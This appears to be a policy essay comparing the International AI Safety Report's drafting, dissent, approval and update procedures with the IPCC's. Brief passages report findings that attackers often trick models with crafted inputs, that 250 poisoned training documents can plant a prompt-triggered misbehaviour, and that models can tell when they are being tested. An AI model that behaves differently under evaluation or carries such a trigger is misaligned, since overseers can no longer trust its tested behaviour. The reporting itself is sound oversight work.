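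The 2026 report also weakens the case for leaving numbers out, because it includes forecasts that put the chance of an unusually fast acceleration of AI progress at 20 and 8 per cent. Its writers evidently think that informed guesses about such events can be useful if readers know who made them. The same reasoning seems to apply to loss of control.

The organisers could start with an anonymous survey of the report's 33 writers and 24 senior advisers, asking each for the probability of a carefully defined outcome by a given year, and publish all the answers rather than just the median. This would not be a representative sample of experts, since the group may lean towards concern about AI risks, and the answers would still be guesses. But readers would learn how far the people who had just reviewed the evidence agreed with one another. The survey would also let Narayanan and Hinton register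 their disagreement without writing a formal dissent.

Assessors can also describe a disagreement instead of judging it. Bengio explains that in many cases the 2025 report "does not put forward confident views" because scientists are still working towards a consensus. This is honest, but assessors also have to say which view the evidence favours. Bengio does this, and shows what his view depends on, when he writes that the dangerous capabilities are unlikely to appear within several years unless progress is extremely rapid. His judgement would have been more useful still if he had defined "unlikely" and "extremely rapid".

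### Calibrated uncertainty and recorded dissent

The Report does not meet the marker for calibrated uncertainty. It is open about the limits of the evidence, and the 2026 edition has useful forecasts with numbers and dates. But it gives no fixed meaning to words like "likely" and "plausible", so two statements that use the same word may express different probabilities. In the next edition, the organisers could adopt the IPCC's confidence scale for the key findings and use the IPCC's likelihood terms only where the outcome is well defined.

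The Report partly meets the marker for recorded dissent. The writers present opposing views on the most contested questions, including the view that loss of control is implausible, and the interim report shows that a panel member could put an objection on record. But readers cannot tell how many experts hold each view, or whether the panel agreed on the later reports, which have no page for differing views. An official can rely on the Report to learn what experts disagree about, but not how evenly they are divided.

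## Settling the final text without government approval

When experts disagree about a draft of the Report, the Chair settles the wording. At the IPCC, governments and authors have to agree on every sentence of the summary. This is probably the biggest difference between the two procedures.

### The last steps under the rules

Under the UK government's rules for the interim and 2025 reports, Bengio and the Secretariat seek consensus on the panel. If they fail, he decides. Members can have any disagreement with the near-final version noted. There is no vote, and no government has to approve the text. The rules do not define consensus, so it is unclear whether 32 members could reach one over the objections of the 33rd, and they set no minimum time for reading the near-final version. Bengio can still change the text after members have seen it for the last time.

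The IPCC started with similar rules. *The Politics of Approval*, a scholarly chapter on how governments agree IPCC summaries, says the IPCC's 1991 rules required members to use their best endeavours to reach consensus. Where they failed, they had to explain their differing views and, on request, record them. The Report's rules add a Chair who can end the argument. A member who holds out in a body that needs consensus can force everyone else to compromise, but on the Report's panel that member can get a footnote at most. Members therefore have more reason to persuade Bengio than to keep objecting until he gives in.

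It is less clear whether Bengio shares the final decision with his writers. The rules let him alone decide the final wording. But in the 2025 report he writes that the experts who wrote it, led by the Chair, "collectively had full discretion over its content", and the 2026 report has nearly the same sentence. If he and the lead writers disagreed about a finding, the rules would let him decide, while the newer sentence suggests that they would decide together. Both versions exclude governments, but the difference matters to a reader who wants to know whether one scientist or thirty made a contested judgement.

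### What the front matter commits anyone to

The opening pages of each edition describe the panel's role and include a disclaimer about whose views the text represents. The wording of both changed in autumn 2025.

| Edition | Panel's role | Disclaimer on contributors' and governments' views | Forewords by ministers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | Helped shape the scope and commented on the full draft | "does not represent" | UK, South Korea |
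| 2025 report | No limit stated | "does not represent" | France and UK, jointly |
| Key update, October 2025 | "technical feedback only" | "does not represent" | None |
| Key update, November 2025 | "technical feedback only" | "does not necessarily represent" | None |
| 2026 report | "technical feedback only" | "does not necessarily represent" | UK, India |

The phrase "technical feedback only", which Bengio introduced in the October update, describes what the members did, without indicating whether they agree with the report's conclusions. Someone who corrected three facts about computer chips may accept all of them or none. The next sentence adds that the panel does not endorse any particular policy or regulatory approach, which leaves open whether the members accept the report's findings.

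The new phrase also describes a smaller role than the 2024 rules did, under which the Chair was supposed to seek the panel's consensus on the content. The role may have shrunk, or the organisers may only have become more careful about describing it. Either way, an official whose government dislikes a passage can now stay on the panel without seeming to support it. This makes it easier for governments to take part, but outsiders can infer less from their participation.

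The old disclaimer, that the text did "not represent the views of the Chair", was odd if taken literally, because Bengio had the final say on every word. In the November update he added "necessarily", which allowed for the possibility that he agrees with much of the text. The same word applies to governments, so the change doesn't commit them to anything. All five publications also state that the Chair has ultimate responsibility. That is compatible with the disclaimer if he is vouching for the text as a fair summary of the evidence, including views he rejects.

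Although governments do not approve the text, ministers from the UK and from the host of the summit for which each edition was prepared have written forewords. These are mostly praise and thanks. The Indian minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, comes closest to accepting a finding when he writes in the 2026 report that the world's frameworks for managing AI risks are still immature. But he also says that the edition reviews "concentration of power", a topic that has no section of its own. A foreword is therefore weak evidence that the minister's government has agreed to the text, and no evidence about other governments.

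### What governments approve at the IPCC

People sometimes say that governments approve the IPCC's reports, but this is only partly true. In a factsheet on its procedures, the IPCC (2018) distinguishes three levels of endorsement:

- Approval applies to the Summary for Policymakers. Governments discuss it line by line and have to agree on it, in consultation with the scientists who drafted it.
- Adoption applies to the Synthesis Report, which combines the findings of the three Working Groups. Governments discuss it section by section, although they approve its own summary line by line.
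- Acceptance applies to the long chapters. Governments agree that these give a comprehensive, objective and balanced view of the subject, without discussing individual lines.

After a Working Group has approved its summary, the full IPCC can note substantial disagreements but cannot change the text. The authors may then alter the chapters only to correct minor errors or to make them consistent with the approved summary, and must list those changes in writing. The governments' wording can therefore sometimes end up in the chapters.

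The main safeguard is that the authors attend the approval session, where they explain the findings and judge whether each proposed change fits the underlying chapters. A delegate therefore cannot simply insert a claim that suits their government. According to *The Politics of Approval*, the authors' presence limits how governments can change a sentence but does not always stop them from making it vaguer or deleting it.

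### Berlin, April 2014

Working Group III, which assesses ways of limiting climate change, met in Berlin from 7 to 12 April 2014 to approve its summary. Representatives of 107 governments attended. The authors had already received more than 38,000 comments from experts and governments. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014) records the session in detail.

The worst dispute was about how to group countries. The draft showed emissions for four World Bank income groups, from low to high. The authors argued that income was the most important determinant of emissions among the indicators they had assessed, and that researchers used it widely. Several developing countries objected that a country's income in a single year ignores its history, and that the World Bank's categories had nothing to do with climate change. They proposed other groupings, such as developed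 and developing countries. The authors replied that these would hide how little the poorest countries emit.

Countries were negotiating a new climate treaty at the time, and according to press reports cited by The Third Pole, developing countries feared that the graphs would help industrialised countries reopen the question of who should bear the burden of cutting emissions. The authors offered to remove the word "income" from the section, except in a footnote on methods, and to use four similar groups instead. Several countries refused. After three days without agreement, the meeting deleted every figure in the section that used income groups, along with one that grouped countries by region.

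Other sentences in the same section fared differently, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin's record shows.

| Draft | Approved summary | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions rose faster in 2000–2010 than in each of the previous three decades | Emissions kept rising from 1970 to 2010, with larger absolute increases towards the end | Vaguer |
| Burning fossil fuels caused 80% of the growth in emissions from 2000 to 2010 | Fossil fuels and industrial processes caused about 78% of the increase from 1970 to 2010, and a similar share from 2000 to 2010 | Main finding kept |
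| Energy supply and industry caused about 75% of the growth from 2000 to 2010 | Energy supply 47%, industry 30%, transport 11%, buildings 3% | More detailed |
| Figures on emissions by income group and region | None | Deleted |

Saudi Arabia had wanted to remove the words "fossil fuels" from the second of these. Rajendra Pachauri, then chair of the IPCC, warned the delegates that the organisation would be failing in its responsibility if it suppressed facts, and several governments backed him. The finding about sectors improved after delegates argued over which sectors to mention.

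The Center for American Progress compared the approved summary with a leaked draft and points out that the information in the deleted figures remained in the full report. Researchers could still find it there, but few ministers would look, so most of the intended audience would be unlikely to see it.

Determined authors can get a controversial finding through government approval. *Changing climate change* describes how, in September 2013, China, Saudi Arabia, Brazil and others resisted the carbon budget, the total amount of carbon dioxide that people can emit before warming passes a given level. The budget was reportedly the last part of that summary to win approval. The authors had heard from review comments and rumours that some governments disliked the idea, and had prepared their text accordingly.

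Not all critics of the Berlin session rejected government approval. Robert Stavins, an economist and IPCC author, publicly criticized governments' changes to the summary's section on international cooperation. When some of the press presented this as an attack on the whole IPCC, he replied in Resources that he had meant only that section.

### How summaries change before and during approval

Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016) studied what approval usually does, which one bad week in Berlin cannot show. In *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, they compared drafts and final versions of eight summaries from the assessments completed in 2007 and 2014, using computer measures of readability. They also went through every revision to one summary that they knew well.

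The summaries were about as readable as those of other assessments with professional editors. Government review and approval made some of them easier to read, but not all. In the summary the researchers studied closely, most changes came before the delegates met. The researchers' conference abstract, *How IPCC Science-Policy Interactions Shape Its Policymaker Summaries* (2016), says these earlier changes mostly concerned clarity, scientific rigour and explanation. During the session, the emphasis moved to policy relevance, the range of examples and the finer points of expert judgement.

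This is evidence against the view that governments generally wreck the text, but it comes from people with a stake in the answer. One author, Chris Field, had co-chaired the Working Group that produced one of the 2014 summaries. He called the approval process "a little jewel", according to Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*. Counting revisions by purpose is also a poor measure of how much each one matters. The loss of the Berlin figures would count as only a handful of revisions, easily outnumbered by helpful changes to grammar and examples.

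The study's finding about timing is the most useful one for the Report. If most of the improvements happen before the session, an assessment can get many of them from written comments alone, without letting anyone veto a sentence. The Report's panel already comments on drafts, but it does not approve the final text.

### What agreement is worth

Katharine Mach, lead author of the 2016 study, told Carnegie Science, a research institution, that agreeing on every sentence "builds ownership of the science" among researchers and governments. In *Governmental Approval*, De Pryck and Hulme (2022) also argue that approval makes member states active participants and gives them ownership of the content.

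If one government quotes the Report while negotiating limits on a dangerous use of AI, the other can reply that its nominee provided only technical feedback and that the text is Bengio's. A climate negotiator can't easily say that about an IPCC summary, because their own government agreed to the sentence being quoted. They can still refuse to act on it, but they need a reason other than the science.

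This benefit is easy to overestimate, though, because approval binds a government politically rather than legally, and mostly binds the part of it that sent the delegates. The title of *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas emissions* suggests that little of what the summaries say may reach other politicians and the public, even in a country that helps to approve them.

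Government approval would add several weeks to the report's schedule, which would be inconvenient before a summit but not impossible. Critics of the IPCC model tend to point to delay, but the five to seven years they object to are for a full assessment, and the approval session takes only days. In Berlin, delegates got through a 33-page summary in six days, or five and a half pages a day. At that speed, the ten-page executive summary of the 2025 report would have taken about two days, and the three-page one of 2026 less than a day. Most of the added time would be for governments to study the draft beforehand.

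The veto seems to matter more for AI than the delay does. In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues write that, according to security analyses by AI companies, groups associated with states are using AI tools to help with cyber operations. A government that sponsors such a group could refuse to approve that sentence, and the others would then have to weaken it, delete it or go without a summary. Estimates of which countries lead in AI, or lag in using it, could cause the same kind of dispute as the income groups did in Berlin.

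Government approval also works less well where the evidence is thin. An IPCC author can often defend a sentence by citing decades of measurements. Someone defending a sentence about losing control of AI would have to cite laboratory studies and divided expert opinion, which would give delegates much more room to push for either softer or more alarming wording.

### Two proposals for involving governments

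The Carnegie Endowment's 2024 paper on the future of AI assessments concludes that no single process can be fast, independent and politically accepted at once, so it proposes two. The UN would produce a broad report on AI's risks and benefits every few years, with member states deeply involved, much as they are at the IPCC. A separate body would report on the risks of advanced AI at least once a year. Independent academics would control the text of this second report, and policymakers would do little more than endorse the questions it addresses.

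The UN report could draw on the annual report's technical detail, and a formal request from the UN would give the annual report some standing. The paper warns against tying the two too closely together, because the annual report might then be delayed by the diplomats or have to match the diplomats' findings.

The idea is sensible, but coordination may not fix one weakness. Governments would have two texts to choose from, and a government that disliked a finding in the annual report could cite the milder sentence it had negotiated at the UN. The proposal comes partly from people close to the project, including Kwan Yee Ng, a co-author of the paper who had helped write the interim report. They still criticise the project's procedures, writing that the UK set them unilaterally and gave the Chair full editorial control, whereas the UK government says that the Chair and the panel agreed the rules.

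The paper also describes the UN's committee on atomic radiation (UNSCEAR), whose arrangement is much closer to the Report's. Scientists from 31 countries sit on the committee. Governments supply data and review its drafts but do not approve them, and the UN General Assembly acknowledges the finished reports in resolutions. The paper expresses doubt that this would work as well for AI, because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee avoids economic questions. But the Report already works roughly this way, except that no assembly of governments acknowledges it afterwards.

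Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) try to fit both aims into one process in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, a paper for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Independent experts would draft an annual UN report, and a council of 40 states would review it. Any state could add a footnote recording its dissent. The council would need a two-thirds majority (27 states) to change the text itself, or to approve the report if it could not reach consensus.

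This would have changed the outcome in Berlin. The objecting countries could have attached footnotes to the income figures, but they would have needed support from two-thirds of the council to delete the figures. Readers would have seen both the figures and the objections.

In another respect, the proposal by Morse and colleagues gives governments more power than they have at the IPCC, where authors judge whether a change fits the science. Under the proposal, 27 states could overrule the experts. A group that large could share an interest in playing down a risk, for example if most of its members hoped to attract investment from AI companies. Fourteen states could also withhold approval from the whole report. A better version would let the council add footnotes but not amend the text.

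### Can the panel stand in for approval?

The panel gives the Report some of the benefits that government approval gives the IPCC. Someone in each of about thirty countries sees the draft before publication, can correct mistakes about that country, and can explain the result to ministers. A government that knows the content in advance has less reason to denounce it. The study by Mach and colleagues suggests that comments at this stage may also account for most of the improvement in clarity.

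But the panel's members cannot commit their governments to the text. At an IPCC session, delegates speak for their governments. Only about half of the Report's panel worked for governments in 2025, and a professor on the panel has no authority to accept a finding on a minister's behalf. The organisers also don't say whether the panel reached consensus on any edition. If it did on the 2025 report, they left out useful evidence by not saying so. The United States, which has most of the leading AI companies, is no longer on the list of nominating countries in the 2026 report, so it lacks even the weaker link of having nominated a panel member.

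The organisers could get more commitment from governments, without giving them control of the text, by copying how IPCC governments accept the long chapters. Once the text was final, the organisers could ask each government whether it accepts the Report as a comprehensive, objective and balanced account of the evidence on the topics it covers, and publish the answers. Governments could not bargain over sentences, as they do with the IPCC summary, because the wording would already be fixed.

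Some governments would refuse or not reply, and a short list of acceptances might embarrass the project. Bengio might also feel pressure to soften the next edition so that more governments accept it. Still, a negotiator would learn more from even fifteen acceptances than from thirty nominations, and would learn something from the refusals too.

### Who has the last word

In its first two editions, the Report met the marker for a clear rule on who settles the text. Its rules clearly give the Chair the final decision, so readers don't have to guess whether a ministry cut a sentence with the Chair's formal permission. This is a better choice than line-by-line approval for a report that has to appear every year on a subject where governments are rivals, although it means that no government has agreed to any of the text.

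Who has the final say is a little less clear for the 2026 report, because the 2024 rules on final decisions covered only the first report. The 2026 report says that the writing team jointly had full discretion and that the Chair has ultimate responsibility. It doesn't say what happens if they disagree, which the next edition could settle in one sentence.

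## Updating the Report between editions

The text begins to go out of date once the Chair has settled the wording. The writers stopped work on the 2025 report on 5 December 2024, and the UK government published it on 29 January 2025. In the 55 days between, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, that were much better than any the writers had been able to consider.

A report needs a cut-off date because reviewers cannot check a text that keeps changing. This one was already late, since the UK government's rules had called for publication in the last quarter of 2024, and the Paris summit was due in February. Reopening the chapters to cover o3 would have required another round of review, and there was no time for one.

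### The Chair's note on o3

Bengio left the chapters unchanged and added a two-page "Chair's note" before the key findings. He wrote that o3 had significantly outperformed every earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning, and that it beat many human experts on some of them. On one abstract reasoning test, it had achieved a breakthrough that many experts, including Bengio, had until recently thought out of reach.

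He took this as evidence that progress might stay fast or even speed up. He thought developers might overcome some earlier limitations by giving a model more computing power while it works on a problem, a method called inference scaling. This usually makes a model more expensive to use, but he cited R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as a sign that costs were falling. He thought the results could affect many of the risks in the report, from cyberattacks to loss of control, although the same abilities could also help defenders. Nothing was yet public about how o3 handled open-ended, real-world tasks, so he could neither confirm nor rule out major new risks.

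The note does not have the same standing as the rest of the report. The writers had joint discretion over the main text, but Bengio wrote the note in the first person and does not claim that anyone else agreed with it. He must have written at least the passage on DeepSeek's R1 in the last nine days before publication, because R1 was released on 20 January. The 33 members of the Expert Advisory Panel would hardly have had time to comment.

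This was still a sensible way to handle late news. The note is short, clearly labelled and careful about what was unknown, and the rules gave Bengio the authority to add it. Its weakness is that it relied largely on a company's early results for an unreleased model. OpenAI had claimed that o3 solved about 25 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath, the mathematics test. But in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) put the best score at about 10 per cent at the start of 2025 and at about 25 per cent only by October. They apparently no longer counted OpenAI's original figure.

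The note is also hard for readers to use. Bengio asks them to bear in mind, when reading the risk assessments, that AI has become more capable since the writers finished. He does not say which assessments he would change, or by how much, so an official with no technical background could do little with this advice except be slightly more concerned about every risk.

### The two key updates

The organisers went further in October and November 2025, when they published two short updates between full editions: *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) and *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, the lead writers of the 2026 report, led both.

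| | First key update | Second key update |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 15 October 2025 | 25 November 2025 |
| Subject | Capabilities and what they imply for risks | Technical safeguards and risk management |
| Writers, including the lead writers | 18 | 13 |
| Senior advisers | 23 | 23 |
| Other experts thanked for comments | 5 | 3 |
| Approximate length, with references | 87,000 characters | 83,000 characters |

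Each is less than a tenth as long as the 2025 report, which has nearly a million characters.

In his foreword to the October update, Bengio writes that AI can change significantly within months, sometimes weeks, so one publication a year cannot keep pace. In their article, Bengio and colleagues add that people find it hard to keep an accurate sense of how fast AI is improving when new abilities become ordinary so quickly. In January 2025, "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, were new and their implications uncertain. By October, millions of people used them every day. The article addresses this difficulty by comparing dated results. For example, on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, the best systems answered about 5 per cent of the questions correctly at the start of the year and about 25 per cent by October.

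The October update largely confirms what Bengio had suspected from the o3 results. Bengio and colleagues attribute much of the year's progress to inference scaling and to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. But they could also draw on evidence, scarce in January, for interpreting the scores cautiously. In one study, reasoning models failed on problems above a certain complexity even when they had enough computing power. In another, their scores fell by as much as 65 per cent when researchers rephrased the questions. Success rates on realistic workplace tasks also remained low. The update gives readers a much better idea of what the o3 results meant than the Chair's note did.

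The October update reports that several developers had strengthened the safeguards on their newest models. The November update examines how well safeguards work. It reports that skilled attackers given ten attempts to trick a model with specially written inputs still succeeded about half the time. It also reports that as few as 250 malicious documents in a model's training data could make it misbehave in response to particular prompts.

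### How carefully reviewers checked the updates

The senior advisers and the panel took part in both updates, although the panel gave only technical feedback. The updates' front matter does not describe the steps of the review and, unlike that of the full editions, does not list companies and civil society groups that reviewed the text.

There may have been more outside review than this suggests. The Australian government's *First key update* (2025) and *Second key update* (2025) both name three civil society groups and a company from Australia as contributors. But all four are also listed as reviewers of the 2026 report, and the government revised both pages in June 2026, so it may have reused that list.

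A lighter review would be acceptable for faster updates, provided readers knew about it. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl promise timely evidence "while maintaining the report's high standards". They may have kept that promise, but the updates do not give outsiders enough information to check. The organisers could have solved this by adding a paragraph to each update on who read the drafts and how long they had.

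The updates were also less current than they look. The October update gives scores for Humanity's Last Exam as of August, so they were at least six weeks old on publication, not much less than the 55 days between the 2025 report's cut-off and its publication. The updates shortened the wait between publications but did little to shorten the time it takes to turn evidence into a reviewed text.

The updates came at irregular intervals. The first appeared 259 days after the 2025 report, the second 41 days later, and the 2026 report 70 days after that. In the announcement of the second update, which AAP carried, Bengio said the aim was to "continually" give decision-makers timely updates before the next edition. However, no further update or edition seems to have appeared since the 2026 report came out on 3 February. By 7 October, 246 days had passed, nearly as long as the gap that had persuaded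 the organisers to introduce updates.

The two updates probably came out six weeks apart in the autumn because the full editions follow the calendar of the AI summits. A team that has just finished one edition needs a rest, and then has to plan the next. But AI developers do not slow down after a summit, so an official who consults the Report eight months later gets the most outdated evidence. Publishing the updates in May and September would probably have been more useful, and fixed dates would also let officials plan around them.

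### From the updates to the 2026 report

The updates served partly as early drafts of the 2026 report. Everyone in the updates' writing groups went on to write for the report except Daniel Privitera and Sören Mindermann, who advised the Chair. The eight outside experts thanked in the updates for their comments are all listed among the report's informal reviewers.

Much of the updates' content also carried over into the 2026 report. It lists seven key developments since the 2025 report, and at least five of them repeat findings from the updates, including gold-medal performance on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad and models that can tell when someone is testing them. The November update left out ways for society to resist and recover from harm but said the 2026 report would cover them, which it does in an eight-page section.

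Publishing findings early gives critics a chance to object before they reach the main report, which is an advantage for a project that does not publish its review comments. But there is no sign that the organisers invited objections, and the wording sometimes changed in ways that are hard to interpret. The November update said that at least 12 AI companies "now have" safety frameworks, which are documents on how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. The 2026 report, published in February, said that 12 companies "published or updated" one in 2025. A company that wrote its framework in 2024 and did not update it in 2025 would count under the first description but not the second. Both statements may be right, but the 2026 report's list of developments doesn't show whether anyone counted again.

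The figures for how long AI agents can work on their own may be more confusing to readers of both publications. According to the October publication, the best systems could complete software and reasoning tasks that take a person more than two hours. According to the February one, they could "reliably" complete some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. The press release for the 2026 report, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026), refers to tasks of "multiple hours". A reader who missed the qualifications could think that AI agents had got much worse between October and February.

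### How quickly the half-hour figure aged

The explanation is that the figures assume different success rates. The measure behind them appears to be the time horizon published by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. It works in roughly these steps:

1. METR estimates how long skilled people need for each of a set of tasks, mostly in software.
2. It has an AI model attempt the same tasks.
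3. It fits a curve to the results, which shows how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer.
4. It reads off the length of task at which the curve gives a chosen chance of success, usually 50 or 80 per cent.

The October figure is for a 50 per cent success rate. The list of key developments gives no reference for the half-hour figure, but the figure matches the roughly 30 minutes at 80 per cent that Bengio and colleagues give in their section on future capabilities. So "reliably" seems to mean four times out of five. The stricter threshold is a good choice for officials, since few people would delegate work to a system that fails half the time. But the sentence should have included the percentage, because few employers would describe someone who got one task in five wrong as reliable.

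The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes at 80 per cent success for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. This is about six times the figure in the 2026 report. METR had added an early version of the model to its chart on 8 May, roughly three months after the report was published.

The two numbers are comparable, but not perfectly. They are based on the same threshold and apparently the same method. However, METR introduced a new version of its measurements, *Time Horizon 1.1*, in January 2026, and in March it made a correction that lowered the results for recent models by up to 20 per cent. The half-hour figure may predate both changes. If the correction reduced it to 24 minutes, the increase would be nearly eightfold, so the correction would not explain the difference between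 the two numbers.

The 50 per cent figure for Mythos Preview is a worse basis for comparison, because METR puts it at 16 hours or more and warns that its tasks cannot measure such long horizons reliably. The 80 per cent figure is well below that range, but it is also somewhat uncertain because it depends on the same fitted curve.

A reader in May could not have brought the report up to date by extending its trend. At the 2026 report's doubling time of seven months, the task length would take about 18 months to grow from half an hour to three hours. Even at the AI Security Institute's later estimate of 4.2 months, it would take 11 months. Part of the jump may come from changes in the tests or from one unusually strong model, but an official deciding how closely people must supervise AI agents would still have needed the new measurement.

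Sometimes a test stops being useful. The October update highlighted that the best models solved over 60 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, up from about 40 per cent in late 2024. It also warned that models might have memorised some of the answers. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4 per cent of the audited problems had checks that rejected correct solutions. Readers need to know that they should give the old score less weight, so publishing a new one is not enough.

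### How the IPCC deals with new evidence

The IPCC is much slower. It finished its fifth assessment in November 2014 and its sixth in March 2023, more than eight years later. For the sixth assessment's volume on the physical climate, authors could cite papers that journals had accepted by 31 January 2021. The IPCC released the volume on 9 August, 190 days later, which is about three and a half times the delay for the 2025 report on AI.

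This does less harm in climate science. The world has been warming by roughly 0.2°C per decade, so it warms by about a hundredth of a degree in 190 days. Much of the evidence also consists of long series of measurements, and another half-year of data rarely changes the conclusions.

The IPCC publishes special reports on single subjects between full assessments, and these are its nearest equivalent to the key updates. It produced three during the sixth assessment, on warming of 1.5°C, on land, and on the oceans and frozen regions. Governments asked for the first in December 2015 and received it 34 months later, in October 2018, whereas the International AI Safety Report went from its commission to its second full edition in 27 months.

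Special reports take so long because they go through the same review and approval as a full assessment, so readers can trust them about as much as any other IPCC report. The key updates are far quicker, but readers don't know how much checking the organisers gave up to publish them sooner.

Since 2023, a group led by Piers Forster of the University of Leeds has published yearly figures for the main climate indicators, such as emissions and human-caused warming, to fill the gap between IPCC reports. The group follows the IPCC's methods as closely as it can but works outside the IPCC, so governments do not have to approve the results.

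The Report's organisers could do something similar with very little effort. They could choose perhaps twenty figures that officials are likely to quote, such as the time horizon at 80 per cent, and list them in an online table with the date and source of each. One or two people could update it every month. Writers and reviewers would still have to work out what a new figure means for the risk of cyberattacks, but the table would help officials avoid quoting a time horizon of half an hour when the latest measurement was three hours.

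### Which rules apply now

The rules the organisers followed for the updates and the 2026 report are unclear. The UK government's 2024 procedures covered only the interim and 2025 reports, and were due for review before any further reports. The general principles, such as transparency and neutrality on policy, are not limited to those reports, but they were also due for review.

No revised version of the principles and procedures appears to be public, and the UK government's page for them still showed none in October 2025. The organisers may have revised them later or privately. When the UK government (2025) published the 2025 report, it stated that the report followed the principles and procedures. Bengio and colleagues do not mention these rules when they describe how they produced the 2026 report.

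The organisers seem to have kept following many of the old rules. The Chair still has ultimate responsibility for the text. The government still holds the copyright, although the rules covered only the first two publications on this point. A new list of panel members came out in July 2025, five months after the Paris summit, which fits an old rule to reconsider membership after each summit. An experienced team can work well by habit, and there is no sign that anyone used the gap in the rules to change the findings.

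But someone who wants to object can't rely on habits the way they could on published rules. For example, a panel member who disagreed with the October update had no clear right to a footnote. The rules also don't specify who decides that an update is needed or what review it must go through.

The old document clearly required the organisers to review the rules before the 2026 report, though arguably not before the October 2025 key update, which may not count as a "report". Either they revised the rules and did not make the new version easy to find, or they ignored one of the few instructions that clearly applied to them. A page of new rules would be enough if it set a minimum time for review, gave panel members the same right to record dissent in updates as in full editions, and required any late note by the Chair to list who had seen it.

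## After publication: government backing, corrections and a permanent home

When the 2026 report came out on 3 February, the United States was no longer among the countries that had nominated someone to the Expert Advisory Panel. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) puts the number of nominating countries at 29, plus the UN, the OECD and the European Union, and its list has exactly those 32 entries. The list is therefore complete, even though it opens with the words "including from".

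### Why the United States left

Bengio confirmed at the launch that the United States had declined to back the final report, though he said it had commented on earlier versions. The Department of Commerce, which had supplied the American panel member in 2025, did not answer a journalist's questions about the decision, and there seems to be no public explanation.

American officials may have disliked something in the text, or they may have been avoiding international work on AI altogether. Their record fits the second explanation quite well. At a UN Security Council debate in September 2025, the United States strongly opposed all multilateral initiatives on AI governance, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. In February 2026 only the United States and Paraguay voted against the list of members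 for the UN's new scientific panel on AI. Later that month, at the summit in India, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to Mint's *'US totally rejects global AI governance'*.

The policy had not changed by the autumn. France wanted the G7 countries to set up a group to test advanced models and share information about incidents, but the United States would not join the other six in a statement. UA.News' *US rejects France's G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026), relaying reporting by Politico Europe, quotes an unnamed White House official who called the French plan vague and worried about bureaucracy. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasts President Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with the position of even China's leader, Xi Jinping, whose country is still on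 the Report's list.

None of these statements mentions the Report, though, and rejecting global governance is a weak reason to reject a document that recommends no policies and binds nobody. Kratsios's other complaint in India, about a focus on "safety and speculative risks", fits the 2026 report better, since its whole chapter on risks concerns emerging ones. If the Americans objected to particular findings, it would be useful to know which.

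### What backing means when nobody approves the text

The published rules include no step in which a government signs anything. In its press release, the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report describes the 2026 report as "backed by an Expert Advisory Panel" of nominees. The backing therefore comes from the nominees, who contributed only technical feedback, according to the report itself. Journalists can easily misreport this as backing by thirty countries.

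American officials probably refused to let their country's name appear. If every government had that choice, the list is slightly better evidence of support than it looks, because 29 governments could have withdrawn after their nominees saw a draft and did not. The organisers could easily confirm that every government had the choice, but for now readers have to infer it from one apparent refusal.

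The Report has probably lost little evidence, since American institutions and companies still supplied many of its writers and reviewers. The writers may have missed whatever American officials know from the government's testing of models, but those officials commented on earlier versions.

The loss of standing is more serious, because most of the leading developers are American and Washington makes the decisions that matter most for them. A European negotiator who quotes the 2026 report there cannot even say that the US government chose to take part. Some American officials may also distrust a report with a Chinese nominee and no American one.

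The way the United States withdrew also makes the Report less transparent. It commented on drafts and then refused to be associated with the text, but the opening pages of the 2026 report don't mention this. The writers may have changed passages to satisfy American officials who withdrew anyway. Readers of an IPCC assessment could check for such changes by looking up the comments on its drafts.

### What happens when someone finds a mistake

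Suppose an official notices that the 2026 report's claim about an AI agent in a cyber competition seems to merge two competitions. The official could write to the report's e-mail address for enquiries, at the British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but the published rules do not specify who would examine the complaint, how soon they would answer, or where a correction would appear.

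The change log on the UK government's web page for the 2025 report has two entries, one for publication on 29 January 2025 and one for the addition of translations on 18 February. The government has since withdrawn the page and directs readers to the Report's own website for updates and future editions, so any later corrections would be there. The executive summary of the 2025 report also exists in Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish, so a correction to it would have to be made in six languages.

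On 5 February 2026, two days after the launch, the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report reissued its press release with a notice that it had made changes. Readers of the Report itself need corrections that are flagged and dated in the same way.

The original press release repeats only part of the doubtful claim, giving the agent's place in the top 5 per cent but not the figure of 77 per cent. If the report did conflate two competitions, the press release may be right and the report wrong. A journalist who compared the two could not tell which was correct.

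The IPCC adopted a protocol for errors in 2011, after criticism of its slow response to the glacier mistake. Anyone can report a possible error. The leaders of the relevant Working Group check the claim with the authors, and the IPCC publishes confirmed corrections as errata. The protocol covers only factual errors that the authors could have avoided with the information they had at the time. It excludes new research and differences of interpretation, so critics cannot use it to reopen arguments settled during review.

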